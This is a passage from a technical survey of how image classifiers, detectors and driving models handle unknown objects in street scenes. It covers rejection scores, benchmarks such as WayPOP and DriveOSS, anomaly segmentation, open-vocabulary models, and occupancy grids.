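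The team then trained an ordinary classifier for longer and on more varied images, without changing the softmax threshold method. On the 200-category collection, the threshold method's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. The best reported result for a specialised method had been 79.3%, and another specialised method rose from 78.2% to 82.5% with the same improved training. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods had therefore come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

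Later work has limited the finding. Wang and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, confirmed it on small collections but found the reverse on large ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran the most controlled test so far. They applied 21 rejection methods to 56 versions of a single network design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and used eight sets of unfamiliar images. Rejection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original training recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so extra accuracy made almost no difference on average.

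The two results can both hold because the studies varied different things. ResNets differ mainly in depth, so the near-perfect correlation within that family suggests that larger networks improve at both tasks. Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and varied the training. Some modern training recipes raise accuracy by blending pairs of images, but these recipes also narrowed the range of the top scores, so the scores for known and unknown objects overlapped more. A developer who gains accuracy from a new training recipe should therefore measure rejection again rather than assume that it has improved too.

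Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether rejection methods merely detect the classifier's own mistakes. This was partly true of the softmax method. Its AUROC was 90.7% for separating unknown images from known images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but 67.7% for separating them from known images it had mislabelled. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases. On a road, the softmax method would often reject unusual pedestrians and cyclists that are hard to classify, so a planner might lose a usable label when the scene is difficult.

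### Which reported gains survive

Outlier exposure had some of the best results on small benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues reran it on these benchmarks, it raised the softmax method's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%. On larger collections it did worse than ordinary training, which averaged 82.7% with the maximum logit score. Outlier exposure averaged 78.9% when the outliers were photographs of places and 71.5% when they came from a broad collection of web images. Wang and colleagues attribute the success on small benchmarks largely to overlap between the training outliers and the test images, which produced very similar features. It is difficult to find a collection of outliers that overlaps in this way with everything a large classifier might be shown.

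Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same effect for methods that use unknown images to tune a rejection score after training. The usual check tunes the score on half of the images in an unknown dataset and tests it on the other half. This shows that the method has not memorised single images, but it may still have learned to recognise the dataset. If all the "unknown" images are of plants, for example, the method may simply learn to reject whatever looks a bit like a daisy. Lee and Kang instead tuned each score on several unknown datasets and tested it on one that it had never seen. The table gives the AUROC for both checks, in per cent:

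| What the tuning could use | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no tuning) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| All the network's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, tuning on all the features seemed to gain almost 10 points, but only about 2.5 of those remained on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, this method looked best under the usual check, with a gain of almost 14 points, but it did 6 points worse than no tuning on new data. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset passed the test. So did the untuned score in the first row, which is the ratio between an image's distance to the nearest category and the spread of its distances to all the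 categories. This score beat a leading version of the Mahalanobis method on 16 of 17 networks.

Rankings also change from one network to the next. In the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, a method called SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely with how the network was trained. SCALE and similar methods reshape a network's activations in ways that suit the original training recipe, and newer recipes change those activations. GRAM ranked second and was steadier, losing less than two points on average when the recipe changed.

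Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which methods will suit a given network. They used eight measurements of the network's features, such as how tightly the images of each category cluster together, and needed no unknown images for the new network. They trained their predictor on one network design and applied it to another, where it produced a shortlist of methods. The best method on the shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single method used everywhere. This comparison overstates the shortlist's practical benefit, because a developer would still have to pick the right method from it. Still, the result suggests that the instability has a regular cause in how each network arranges its features.

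Nearly all of these tests use everyday photographs, so medical imaging is a useful check on whether their results generalize. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 methods on 14 medical datasets covering tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans, and found that the rankings from everyday photographs did not hold. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, methods that use the network's features perform best on this benchmark. The best method therefore depends on the setting in medical imaging too, as it does in driving and everyday photographs.

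Medical classifiers also need to reject some images of familiar objects. One classifier in the benchmark identifies surgical instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues tested whether the methods could flag frames clouded by smoke, even when the instrument was familiar. A hospital can have a person review such a frame, or a scan from an unfamiliar machine, but a car still has to label a pedestrian in snow. A method that does well on the medical test could therefore be a poor choice for a vehicle.

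### Can a classifier learn to reject every kind of unknown?

The people who build these benchmarks choose the unknowns. *OpenOOD* (2022) describes the common practice in open-set recognition of splitting an existing dataset's categories, training on one part and using the rest as unknowns. In one standard version, six of ten digits are known and the other four are unknown. This choice strongly affects the score. In the Oxford team's ImageNet test, switching from distant to similar categories lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while raising the number of unknown categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. A developer can therefore make the same method look better or worse by choosing different unknowns.

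Li and colleagues argue that the problem lies in training as well as in benchmarks, because a network trained only to separate its own categories is not trained to keep the information that would identify anything else. To measure how much of this information is lost, they trained a simple classifier directly on the features of both known and unknown images, which no real system could do in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Selecting the most useful features for a particular unknown dataset raised the AUROC of a distance score by more than 10 points on average. In their example, however, the features that helped with one dataset made the score worse on others.

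Theory supports the view that no method works for every unknown. Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only known examples, gets as close as one likes to the best possible result as the examples increase, for every combination of known and unknown objects that the theory allows. They prove that this is impossible if any combination is allowed, because known and unknown objects may then look the same. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it can remain impossible even when the two never look the same. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps. A gap might contain a listed object that nobody has photographed yet or an unknown object, and more examples of known objects can never rule out unknown ones in every gap.

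The result changes if unknown objects are always at least some minimum distance from known ones. A classifier can then accept only inputs that are closer than that distance to a training example. It never accepts an unknown object, and it rejects fewer known objects as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and they report a similar result for cases where the two groups never overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly.

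The guarantee may require a great deal of data. Ten features, each divided into ten steps, produce ten billion cells to cover, and real networks use hundreds of features. Images of real objects occupy only a small part of that space, which is presumably why distance methods work as well as they do. The developer also has to know the minimum distance, and the only way to estimate it is to collect some unknown objects.

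The impossibility results concern rejecting every unknown that is mathematically possible, but a car only has to reject mattresses, ladders, deer and other things that plausibly turn up on roads. Most of these differ from the listed categories in many ways at once. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed in practice because real data are well behaved in this sense.

The reply is weaker against Li and colleagues, because dogs are plausible unknowns for a network trained to recognize cats. It also requires someone to decide which unknowns are plausible, and Lee and Kang's results show how easily a method can adapt only to the chosen examples. A fairer test would use unknown objects from sources not used in tuning, preferably recorded in a different city.

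AUROC counts these failures equally, but for a vehicle some matter less than others. An object that looks like a listed category often behaves like it too, so a vehicle that labels a deer as a dog will still plan for an animal that may run into the road. The dangerous cases are objects that look like a listed category but behave differently, such as the toilet classified as a car.

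## How well can current systems find unknown objects in street scenes?

The rejection tests described so far give a classifier a picture of one object to accept or reject. In an uncropped street scene, the fallen portable toilet takes up a small part of a frame full of cars, kerbs and shadows, so a detector has to propose a region around it before any method can score how familiar it looks.

Training works against finding unknown objects, because unlabelled things count as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They painted artificial objects into street photographs and trained a detector to report them as an extra "unknown" category. When they removed 2,741 of the objects from the pictures and repeated the training, average precision on real photographs of road anomalies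 barely changed, from 26.0 to 25.8. When they instead left those objects in the pictures but removed their labels, it fell to 20.0, because the detector had learned to ignore things like them.

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration that detectors can also fail by mislabeling unknown objects. The detectors located some unknown objects but gave them known labels, which lowered their precision on the known categories, according to *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024). Dhamija and colleagues' measure of this effect, Wilderness Impact, is still in use. If a detector reports 100 known objects, and unknown objects cause it to report seven more, the impact is 7%.

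Schmarje and colleagues consider overlooking an object a more serious error than mislabelling it, since a car that mistakes an unknown obstacle for a vehicle may still plan sensibly around it. Mislabelling can also be fatal, as the Tempe crash showed, but the planner at least receives information about the object.

Ilyas and colleagues compared three detectors trained on the same known objects. The first was a standard detector, and any box it drew around an unknown object counted as a detection, whatever the label. The second used VOS, a method that trains a detector to classify its boxes as known or unknown but not to propose new ones. The third was also trained on the painted objects.

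| Detector | Obstacles placed on roads | Anomalies in web photographs | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.5% found, 144 false detections | 60.9%, 6,772 false | 28.7%, 3,932 false |
| VOS | 2.9%, 17 false | 39.8%, 2,359 false | 17.3%, 921 false |
| Trained on painted objects | 85%, 471 false | 57.3%, 1,222 false | 64.6%, 2,565 false |

The ordinary detector missed about three quarters of the obstacles on the road, and a better rejection score could not have recovered any of them.

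### Teaching a detector what an object is

One remedy is to give the detector an objectness score, which estimates whether a region contains some object, whatever its category. *Beyond Known Objects* presents a system called NAN-SPOT that gets such a score from an existing detector without retraining it. For every candidate box, the detector's last layer produces a list of numbers $z$, and NAN-SPOT computes from it the negative-aware norm:

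$$\text{NAN}(z) = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i \text{ above zero}}$$

For the list (2, −1, 3, 0), the absolute values add up to 6 and two entries are positive, so the norm is 6/2 = 3. For (1, 1, 2, 2), the sum is still 6 but four entries are positive, so the norm is 6/4 = 1.5. A response concentrated in a few entries therefore scores higher than one with the same total spread over many.

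The norm separates unknown objects from background better than the detector's ordinary confidence does, but it is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes at the edge of the picture. NAN-SPOT therefore feeds the norm into a small classifier together with the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the picture's edges. A box with high confidence keeps its known label. A box with low confidence but high objectness is labeled "unknown", and the system discards the rest.

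For street scenes, the evidence for NAN-SPOT consists of a few example pictures. It was measured on COCO-Open, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,853 labelled unknown objects. NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of these objects, averaged over looser and stricter standards for how closely a predicted box must match the labelled one. The best earlier system found 37.6% and needed 140 hours of training on a powerful processor, whereas NAN-SPOT's small classifier trained in about a minute. NAN-SPOT also gave unknown objects a known label 308 times, compared with 881 for the next best system. The norm contributed little, since NAN-SPOT still found 37.4% of the unknown objects without it. Much of the gain may come from the roughly 400 training pictures in which people had labelled unknown objects as well as known ones.

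UNCOVER was built for driving and changes how the detector is trained. Many detectors score a box by how closely it matches one labelled object, so a badly placed box scores low even when it is full of objects. Schmarje and colleagues train theirs to predict the share of the box covered by labelled objects. (They call this occupancy, meaning area in the picture rather than space around the car.) Suppose a box with an area of 100 overlaps two parked cars by 45 each, and each car has an area of 150. The usual measure divides the area shared by the box and one car by their combined area, which gives 45 ÷ 205, or 22%. The coverage is 90%. A detector is likely to place its boxes poorly around objects unlike those it was trained on, so a score that is less sensitive to placement helps most with unknown objects.

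UNCOVER also learns an "unknown" category from everyday photographs, which are combined with street scenes during training. When the car is driving, UNCOVER restores low-scoring boxes that the usual filter discards if their predicted coverage is high enough. This raised recall on Lost and Found, a set of pictures of small objects placed on roads, to 58.6%, from 48.6% with the detector's built-in objectness score. On Cityscapes, the unknowns were mostly movable things that the benchmark ignores, such as bins, pushchairs and animals. UNCOVER found only 15.7% of these objects, which are often small and partly hidden.

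It also detected some road markings and shadows as objects. An optional filter uses depth to remove these. Every part of an upright object is at about the same distance from the car, whereas a painted arrow, like the road, gets steadily farther away towards its tip. With depth from paired cameras, the filter cut false detections on the road by about a quarter on both datasets without lowering recall. Because it relies on this difference in depth, the filter could also remove real objects that lie flat, such as a sheet of metal.

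### Scoring every pixel

Anomaly segmentation avoids proposals by giving every pixel a score. An overlooked object then still gets a score, though possibly a low one.

Many of the strongest methods build on Mask2Former, a network that divides a picture into overlapping masks and gives each one probabilities for the known categories and for "void", meaning none of them. Adding up the masks at a pixel gives a score $q_k$ for each category $k$. A method called "rejected by all", or RbA, then computes

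$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_k \tanh(q_k)$$

where tanh keeps any one category from contributing more than 1. Three pixels with invented scores show how it behaves:

| Pixel | Largest category scores | RbA |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Road 0.95 | −0.74 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Person 0.50, bicycle 0.45 | −0.88 |
| Mattress | Road 0.10, car 0.05 | −0.15 |

With a threshold of −0.2, only the mattress counts as unknown. The person with the bicycle, whom the softmax method rejected in the earlier example, is accepted here because two categories fit the pixel and their scores are added together.

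Shoeb and colleagues collected results for 25 such methods. Four of them show how much the ranking depends on the measure. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, falls when false alarms far outnumber the rare unknown pixels, which has little effect on AUROC. FPR95 here is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged when 95% of unknown pixels are detected. The F1 score counts whole objects, so a small object weighs as much as a large one.

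| Method | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | Lost and Found: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| PixOOD (no outliers in training) | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| RbA (with outliers) | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| LR (with outliers) | 92.0 | 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |

RbA is nearly perfect on the obstacle track when scored by pixel, but much weaker when scored by whole object. On Lost and Found, it flags more than a fifth of the ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the unknown ones, a measure called FPR95. LR is the best of all 25 methods at finding whole objects, but its FPR95 on Lost and Found is 100%. It relies on a model that first divides the image into segments, so it probably gives the lowest possible score to objects that never got a segment. If so, this failure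 resembles that of a detector that misses an object because it generated no proposal for it.

The accurate methods also have drawbacks. RbA and two other leading methods use a network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. In the comparison by Schmarje and colleagues, UNCOVER processed 26 pictures a second, while two segmentation methods processed about three. Training with outliers can also make a network worse at recognizing the known categories. In Shoeb and colleagues' own experiments, it lowered RbA's score on those categories by 2.5 points.

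### Painting unknown objects into the training pictures

Detectors trained on street photographs with AI-generated objects added have the best published results for drawing boxes around unknown objects in street scenes. To make the training data, Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual on a street and got 90, including alligators and vacuum cleaners. They used an image generator to add these objects to driving photographs, either in place of a car or other object from a known category or on an empty stretch of road. They then used another model, Grounding DINO, to tighten the box around each new object, discard attempts that had produced nothing, and find cases where the generator had replaced a car with another car, of which there were 1,307.

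Checking and tightening the boxes improved detection more than any other part of the method. Average precision on obstacles placed on roads rose from 1.3 with the original, loose boxes to 46.9 with the tightened ones.

No single version did best on every test. One detector reached the highest average precision on those obstacles, 57.6, compared with 48.5 for the best earlier result. Another did best on anomalies in web photographs (29.4, up from 22.7) and on Fishyscapes (39.2, up from 22.7). Scores on the known categories fell by about 2 points, mainly on rare ones such as bicycles and trailers.

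Detectors trained with outliers can score well because some of those outliers also appear in the test, as happened with outlier exposure on small benchmarks. Twenty of the 90 training objects also appear in the test pictures, so Ilyas and colleagues retrained without them. One detector lost at most 1.5 points. Another lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it lost 4.1 when they instead removed 20 objects that appear in none of the tests. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from less variety in training, not from the removal of objects that appear in the tests.

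### What the benchmarks count as unknown

Dangerous objects rarely appear during recording, so most benchmarks add them deliberately. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest benchmark for street scenes with tracking across several cameras. For lidar, *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 drives recorded in sunshine, rain, snow and darkness.

| Benchmark | What counts as unknown | How the objects got there |
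|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Small hazards on the road, 37 kinds | People placed them |
| Fishyscapes | A selection from Lost and Found, plus objects outside the Cityscapes categories | Placed, or pasted into pictures |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Anomalies anywhere in the picture (26 kinds), or obstacles on the road (31 kinds) | Web photographs, or placed |
| DriveOSS | Anything outside 19 categories on or right beside the drivable surface | Mostly household and street objects, some placed and some met by chance |
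| WayPOP | About 670 3D models outside 22 categories, including guitars, kegs and trampolines | A computer rendered them into real Waymo recordings |

Benchmarks define unknown objects differently, and these differences affect the scores. DriveOSS counts a rubbish bin at the kerb as an unknown object but excludes the same bin on the far side of the pavement. WayPOP counts an inserted alligator as unknown but excludes the real animals in Waymo's recordings, such as a dog on the pavement.

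Tests with inserted objects may also be misleading, because a network may detect the editing rather than the object. Mohan and colleagues tested this on a development version of WayPOP by making the insertions gradually more realistic, with matching light, proper overlaps and adjusted colours. RbA's score on unknown objects fell from 38.0 to 29.9 and a similar method's fell from 38.4 to 24.3, while scores on known objects hardly changed. Visible editing flaws had therefore accounted for some of the methods' earlier performance on unknown objects. The same problem probably inflates scores on the part of Fishyscapes made by pasting objects into images, which is one reason Shoeb and colleagues left that benchmark out of their survey.

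WayPOP scores each method by panoptic quality, which is its score for finding objects multiplied by its score for outlining the ones it finds. PoDS had the best result for unknown objects on the main test, at 34.6. It outlined unknown objects well (79.8) but was much worse at finding them (43.4).

Tracking was weaker still. The outlines of the same unknown object typically overlapped by only 15% from one picture to the next. For the front camera, even a tracker given perfect outlines scored 59.9 out of 100 at keeping track of which object was which. Adding the assumption that unknown objects never move raised the score to 68.4. This assumption works in WayPOP because none of the inserted objects moves. Uber's software also treated "other" objects as stationary.

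### Size, distance and sensors

Small objects are much harder to find. Ilyas and colleagues report average precision by the size of the object in the picture, and these are the best results among their detectors:

| Test pictures | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles placed on roads | 47.4 | 76.1 | 90.2 |
| Anomalies in web photographs | 7.4 | 15.5 | 64.2 |
| Fishyscapes | 19.7 | 66.5 | 61.2 |

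"Small" objects cover less than about 32 by 32 pixels, and most objects look that small from far enough away. With a typical camera, whose focal length might be 1,000 pixels, a box half a metre wide spans 33 pixels at 15 metres and 12 pixels at 42 metres. Uber's car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within its own limits, so the "small" column would have been the most relevant one for that car.

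The DriveOSS results for lidar are poor, even though lidar measures distance directly. The best method had an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR95 of 32.7%. When Yan and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance, as a car would have to, the overlap between the points the method flagged and the truly unknown ones was 1.07%.

These figures are consistent because unknown points are so rare, at about 308 per test frame. If a frame has 100,000 points, an FPR95 of 32.7% means that the system wrongly flags about 32,600 known points and correctly flags about 293 unknown ones, which gives an overlap of about 0.9%.

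Combining cameras and lidar has improved detection of unknown objects in some tests and worsened it in others. In DriveOSS, adding cameras to one lidar network made it much better at labelling known objects on familiar kinds of drives. But it lowered the AUROC for unknown objects under all five rejection scores, in one case from 70.8% to 47.3%, which is worse than chance. In WayPOP, adding lidar to RbA's cameras raised its score on unknown objects from 31.9 to 34.1, though the lidar data is partly artificial because the inserted objects were never on the road. Yan and colleagues suggest that features tuned to recognise known categories across two sensors may not separate unknown objects from known ones.

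### Do open-vocabulary models end the problem?

Some models label objects by matching them to phrases instead of using categories fixed in training, but they can choose only from the phrases they are given. Most of these models build on CLIP, which was trained on an enormous number of captioned pictures. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, another part does the same for a phrase, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and phrase match. To label part of a picture, the model compares that part's numbers with those of each phrase and picks the closest. Nobody has to collect training pictures of mattresses to add "mattress" as a label, because CLIP can already turn the word into numbers that are comparable with a picture's.

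Somebody still has to supply the word. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, argue that no vocabulary written in advance can cover every anomaly and that a very long one makes the model worse at known categories. Their system, Clipomaly, looks for the word after it has found the object:

1. It compares every part of the picture with the names of the known categories and marks the parts where no name clearly wins.
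2. It joins the most uncertain parts into an unknown region.
3. It draws up candidate words for the whole picture, from a dictionary or from a separate model that tags pictures.
4. It picks the word whose match covers the unknown region best, adds it to the vocabulary and labels the picture again.

On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, Clipomaly reached an AUPRC of 84.7, compared with 82.4 for the best method that doesn't use words, but its FPR95 was worse (14.9% against 9.2%). On the larger SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, it came sixth, with 92.2 against the leader's 96.1. The best version of Clipomaly needs the tagging model, which Reichard and colleagues say may be too demanding for a car's computer. With the dictionary instead, its AUPRC on RoadAnomaly was 76.5.

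Clipomaly also names the unknown objects it finds, which few other methods do. The names would let a planner tell a deer from a barrier. But Clipomaly always starts from the most uncertain tenth of the picture, so it looks for unknown objects even on an ordinary street. This seems to do little harm, since accuracy on the known Cityscapes categories fell only from 69.8 to 69.6.

Mohan and colleagues tested the simpler approach of giving a model general phrases for anything unexpected. With the same phrases, four of the five open-vocabulary models scored 1.0 or less on unknown objects. Three of them first use a fixed list of training categories to choose which regions to keep, so they discard most objects outside that list before using the phrases.

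The fifth model, ODISE, had learned from captions instead of category labels and did far better, but its score depended on the wording:

| Phrases for unknown objects | Score, unknown | Score, known |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown object" | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| "foreign object" | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| "unknown object", "unseen object", "novel object", "foreign object" | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| "object", "thing", "item", "entity" | 17.7 | 24.0 |
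| "road hazard", "road debris", "fallen object", "obstacle" | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Ten phrases, including "lost cargo" and "debris" | 30.9 | 24.1 |

The score on unknown objects quadruples from the top row to the bottom, while the score on known ones stays within half a point. A developer who checked only the known categories would not notice that a phrase worked badly. "Unknown object" probably does worst because people who write captions describe what they see and rarely call it unknown.

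Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect in training. When they named the extra category "anomaly" instead of "OOD", average precision rose from 21.4 to 26.9 on web photographs but fell by 1.7 points on Lost and Found.

A set of prompts is therefore still a category scheme. It is much easier to extend than older schemes, because adding a category takes a word and no training pictures. But while the car is driving, the model can choose only among the phrases it has. "Obstacle" and "debris" are catch-all categories like Uber's "other", and their boundaries depend on how people happened to use those words in captions.

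Schmarje and colleagues gave Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, a list of possible road objects written by a language model. It found 30.5% of the unknown objects in Cityscapes and 74.0% of those in Lost and Found, compared with 15.7% and 58.6% for UNCOVER, but it was too slow for real-time driving. YOLO-World, a faster open-vocabulary detector, found 12.2% and 33.7%.

### Driving models that meet something strange

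Finding an object is useful only if the car then responds. Newer driving models learn the whole task together, from camera image to steering, and some include a language model with broad general knowledge. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models in the driving simulator CARLA. The test was closed-loop, meaning that each decision changed what the car met next. It used 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same place and traffic, but the second had one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales blocking the road.

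| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar route | Success, changed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (vision-language) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Orion (vision-language) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of all objects | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | True positions of all objects | 97.0% | 95.3% |

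Across the seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. SimLingo, which draws on general knowledge from language, had one of the largest falls, so such knowledge did not reliably protect a model. The rule-based driver's success rate barely fell, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so its result shows mainly that the routes were passable.

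PlanT receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it cannot miss any, yet its combined score fell the most, dropping by 69.5% on fully blocked roads. In one such case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed. The models' training had included few or no situations where the right response was to stop and wait.

In the most extreme scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. Scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to the printed road, and TransFuser++ hit the wall although its lidar could measure it. Printed walls are an uncommon hazard, but the result shows that a learned model can fail to use a sensor that registers an obstacle.

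The drops in performance measured in CARLA could be larger or smaller on real roads. *LaWanle* (2026), which tests leading driving models on turns, leaves CARLA out because models can adapt to its game-like images and small number of scripted scenes. Fail2Drive reduces the second problem by adding new scenes, but its images are still game-like.

Collisions had similar causes in a different simulator, one built from real recordings. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined a model called DiffusionDrive in staged conflicts with other road users. In 95.9% of the collisions, the model had detected the other road user beforehand, so better detection alone would have prevented few of those crashes. These road users belonged to known categories, however, and the figure would surely be lower for unknown objects.

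### Crash objects and false alarms

Few of the objects from the robotaxi crashes would count as unknown in these benchmarks. Cityscapes, DriveOSS and WayPOP all include poles in their known categories, so a utility pole like the one in Phoenix would count as known. A pickup towed backwards would also count as a known vehicle. Hanging chains are closer to the benchmarks' unknown objects, but those are mostly compact things that stand or lie on the ground. Nearly all of them are also stationary, and Shoeb and colleagues list moving unknown objects among the gaps that new datasets should fill.

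The benchmarks also understate the problem of false alarms on a real road. Both benchmarks in Shoeb and colleagues' survey score only the road surface, which a car would first have to identify, and ignore flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. RbA's FPR95 on the obstacle track is 0.08%. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of a picture, that is an average of 400 false pixels per picture, enough for several phantom obstacles if they cluster, and a car processes at least ten pictures a second. Some phantom obstacles would disappear in the next picture, but one caused by a patch of fresh tar, for example, would remain.

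Whether a given recall is good enough depends on how often cars meet unknown objects. A detector that finds 85% of obstacles misses about one in seven, so a fleet that meets seven a year would miss about one a year, while a fleet that meets seven an hour would miss about one an hour. Benchmarks made by placing objects on a road or rendering them into recordings don't measure how often cars meet such objects in normal driving.

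## Can a vehicle avoid an object without classifying it?

A car can steer round a mattress if it knows which part of the road the mattress fills. It does not need the word "mattress", nor does it need to know that mattresses are missing from its category list. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, put this argument formally. They count a trip as successful if the car reaches its destination without ever entering space that an obstacle fills. Checking each obstacle in turn gives the same answer as checking once against all the filled space together:

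$$\prod_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[x_t \notin O_i] = \mathbf{1}[x_t \notin O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_M]$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's position at time $t$, $O_i$ is the space that obstacle $i$ fills, and $\mathbf{1}[\,]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The right-hand side depends only on the combined space the obstacles fill, so the planner doesn't need their names or the boundaries between them.

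The proof assumes that the planner knows which space is occupied at every moment, including future ones. For a moving object, the planner has to forecast that space, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a class label helps. The proof also assumes that the car must never touch any obstacle, so it has to avoid a plastic bag as strictly as a wall. Most of the dispute over avoiding objects without classifying them concerns these two assumptions.

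These gaps matter less for a vehicle with few ways to respond. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) represents every obstacle to an automated rail vehicle as a cube with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres. It argues that learned classification is not ready for licensing, and that simple driving decisions depend on whether something is there, not on what it is. A train brakes for both a cow and a fallen tree because it cannot steer round either. What the object is matters more for a car, which can steer and usually has traffic close behind it.

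A system that doesn't name objects may still sort them into categories, as MIT's entry did in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on a closed course. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team first labelled anything car-sized as a car, which caused many false alarms in cluttered scenes. The team then switched to two abstract types, "static obstacles" and moving "tracks". Stationary things could seem to move as the car's viewpoint changed, so the software reported movement only above 3 m/s (about 7 mph). During the race, another driverless car crept towards MIT's. MIT's car treated it as stationary and kept replanning a path around it until the two touched. The software would also have treated a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s as static, as Uber's software treated "other" objects.

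### Mapping filled and empty space

An occupancy grid divides the area around a vehicle into cells and stores the probability that something fills each one. The method dates from 1989, according to *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026). Its inventor explains the arithmetic in *Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013). Every cell starts at 50%, which means that the car knows nothing about it. If one reading suggests a probability $P_1$ and an independent reading suggests $P_2$, multiplying their odds gives the odds for the combined probability $P$:

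$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{P_1}{1-P_1} \times \frac{P_2}{1-P_2}$$

Most software stores the log-odds, $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because each new reading then takes only one addition. With invented readings, a cell might develop like this:

| Reading | Probability from this reading alone | Log-odds added | Total | Probability for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 50% |
| A weak return from the cell | 70% | +0.85 | 0.85 | 70% |
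| A stronger return | 80% | +1.39 | 2.23 | 90% |
| A beam passes through the cell | 30% | −0.85 | 1.39 | 80% |

The standard method also limits how far the total can go in either direction. Suppose a waiting car has found a cell empty 100 times in ten seconds, and a person then steps into it. Without a limit, at 0.85 per reading, the total would be −85, and the grid would need another ten seconds of contrary readings to return to 50%. With a limit of 3.5, five readings, or half a second, are enough.

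A beam that returns from 20 metres away also shows that nothing blocked it on the way. *Real-time Dynamic Object Detection for Autonomous Driving using Prior 3D-Maps* (2018) describes ray casting, which lowers the probability that each cell the beam crossed is occupied and raises it for the cell where the beam stopped. Cells further back stay at 50%, meaning uncertain. The planner can then restrict the car to cells that beams have shown to be empty. The car can avoid the mattress this way even if no detector finds it, because beams don't pass through the cells where it lies. If the sensors lose sight of a person, the person's cells also stay marked as occupied until a beam crosses them. The drawback is that parked cars and corners hide much of a street, so a car that never entered an uncertain cell would hardly move.

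A dynamic occupancy grid adds a velocity to each cell, which the software can estimate from how occupied areas shift between successive grids. This velocity does not depend on a label, so relabeling an object would not erase it the way relabeling erased Elaine Herzberg's tracking history in Tempe. Forecasting future grids is harder, and *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) notes that predicted grids tend to blur and that moving road users can disappear from them. Its method makes one forecast for road users in its listed categories and another for anything that moves. The earlier method it builds on, occupancy flow fields, covered only vehicles and pedestrians.

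### Finding obstacles from the slope between lidar points

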